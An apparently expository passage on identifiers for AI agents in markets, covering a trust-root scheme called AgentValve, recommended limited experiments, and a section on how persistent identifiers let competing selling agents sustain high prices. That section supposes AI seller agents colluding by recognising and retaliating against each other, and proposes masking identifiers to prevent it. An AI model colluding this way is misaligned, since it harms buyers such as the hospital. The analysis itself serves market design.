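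*AgentValve* needs no universal list of people because it limits how much each agent can lose through its network of trusted partners. A new seller must still pay a fee to one of a few "trust roots" to get its first connection. The design spreads the registrar's power among these roots but depends on them to be honest.

Given these drawbacks, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in settings where agents can do the most harm, such as large financial transactions. Agents without an identifier could still use services, perhaps with a limit on their requests. Continued access would leave newcomers some room to build reciprocal relationships, and the experiments would show whether partners treat identified agents better.

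### Helping sellers keep prices high

Identifiers also help suppliers recognise each other. Suppose two suppliers' selling agents compete for the hospital's orders. Each earns 2 per order if both keep their prices high. An agent that undercuts the other earns 3, and both earn 0 in a price war. The payoffs that determine whether cheating is worthwhile are the same as in the running example, so the selling agents need to recognise each other only as often as purchasing agents do. At δ = 0.9, recognising each other a little over 37 percent of the time is enough to sustain high prices.

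If sellers can change names freely, one that undercuts the others may escape retaliation, and the hospital benefits from the lower price. With persistent identifiers that every bidder can see, the seller can no longer escape this way. A market could reduce the risk of retaliation by showing bidders' identifiers only to the buyer, which needs them to check past deliveries, and by publishing the winning bids without names.
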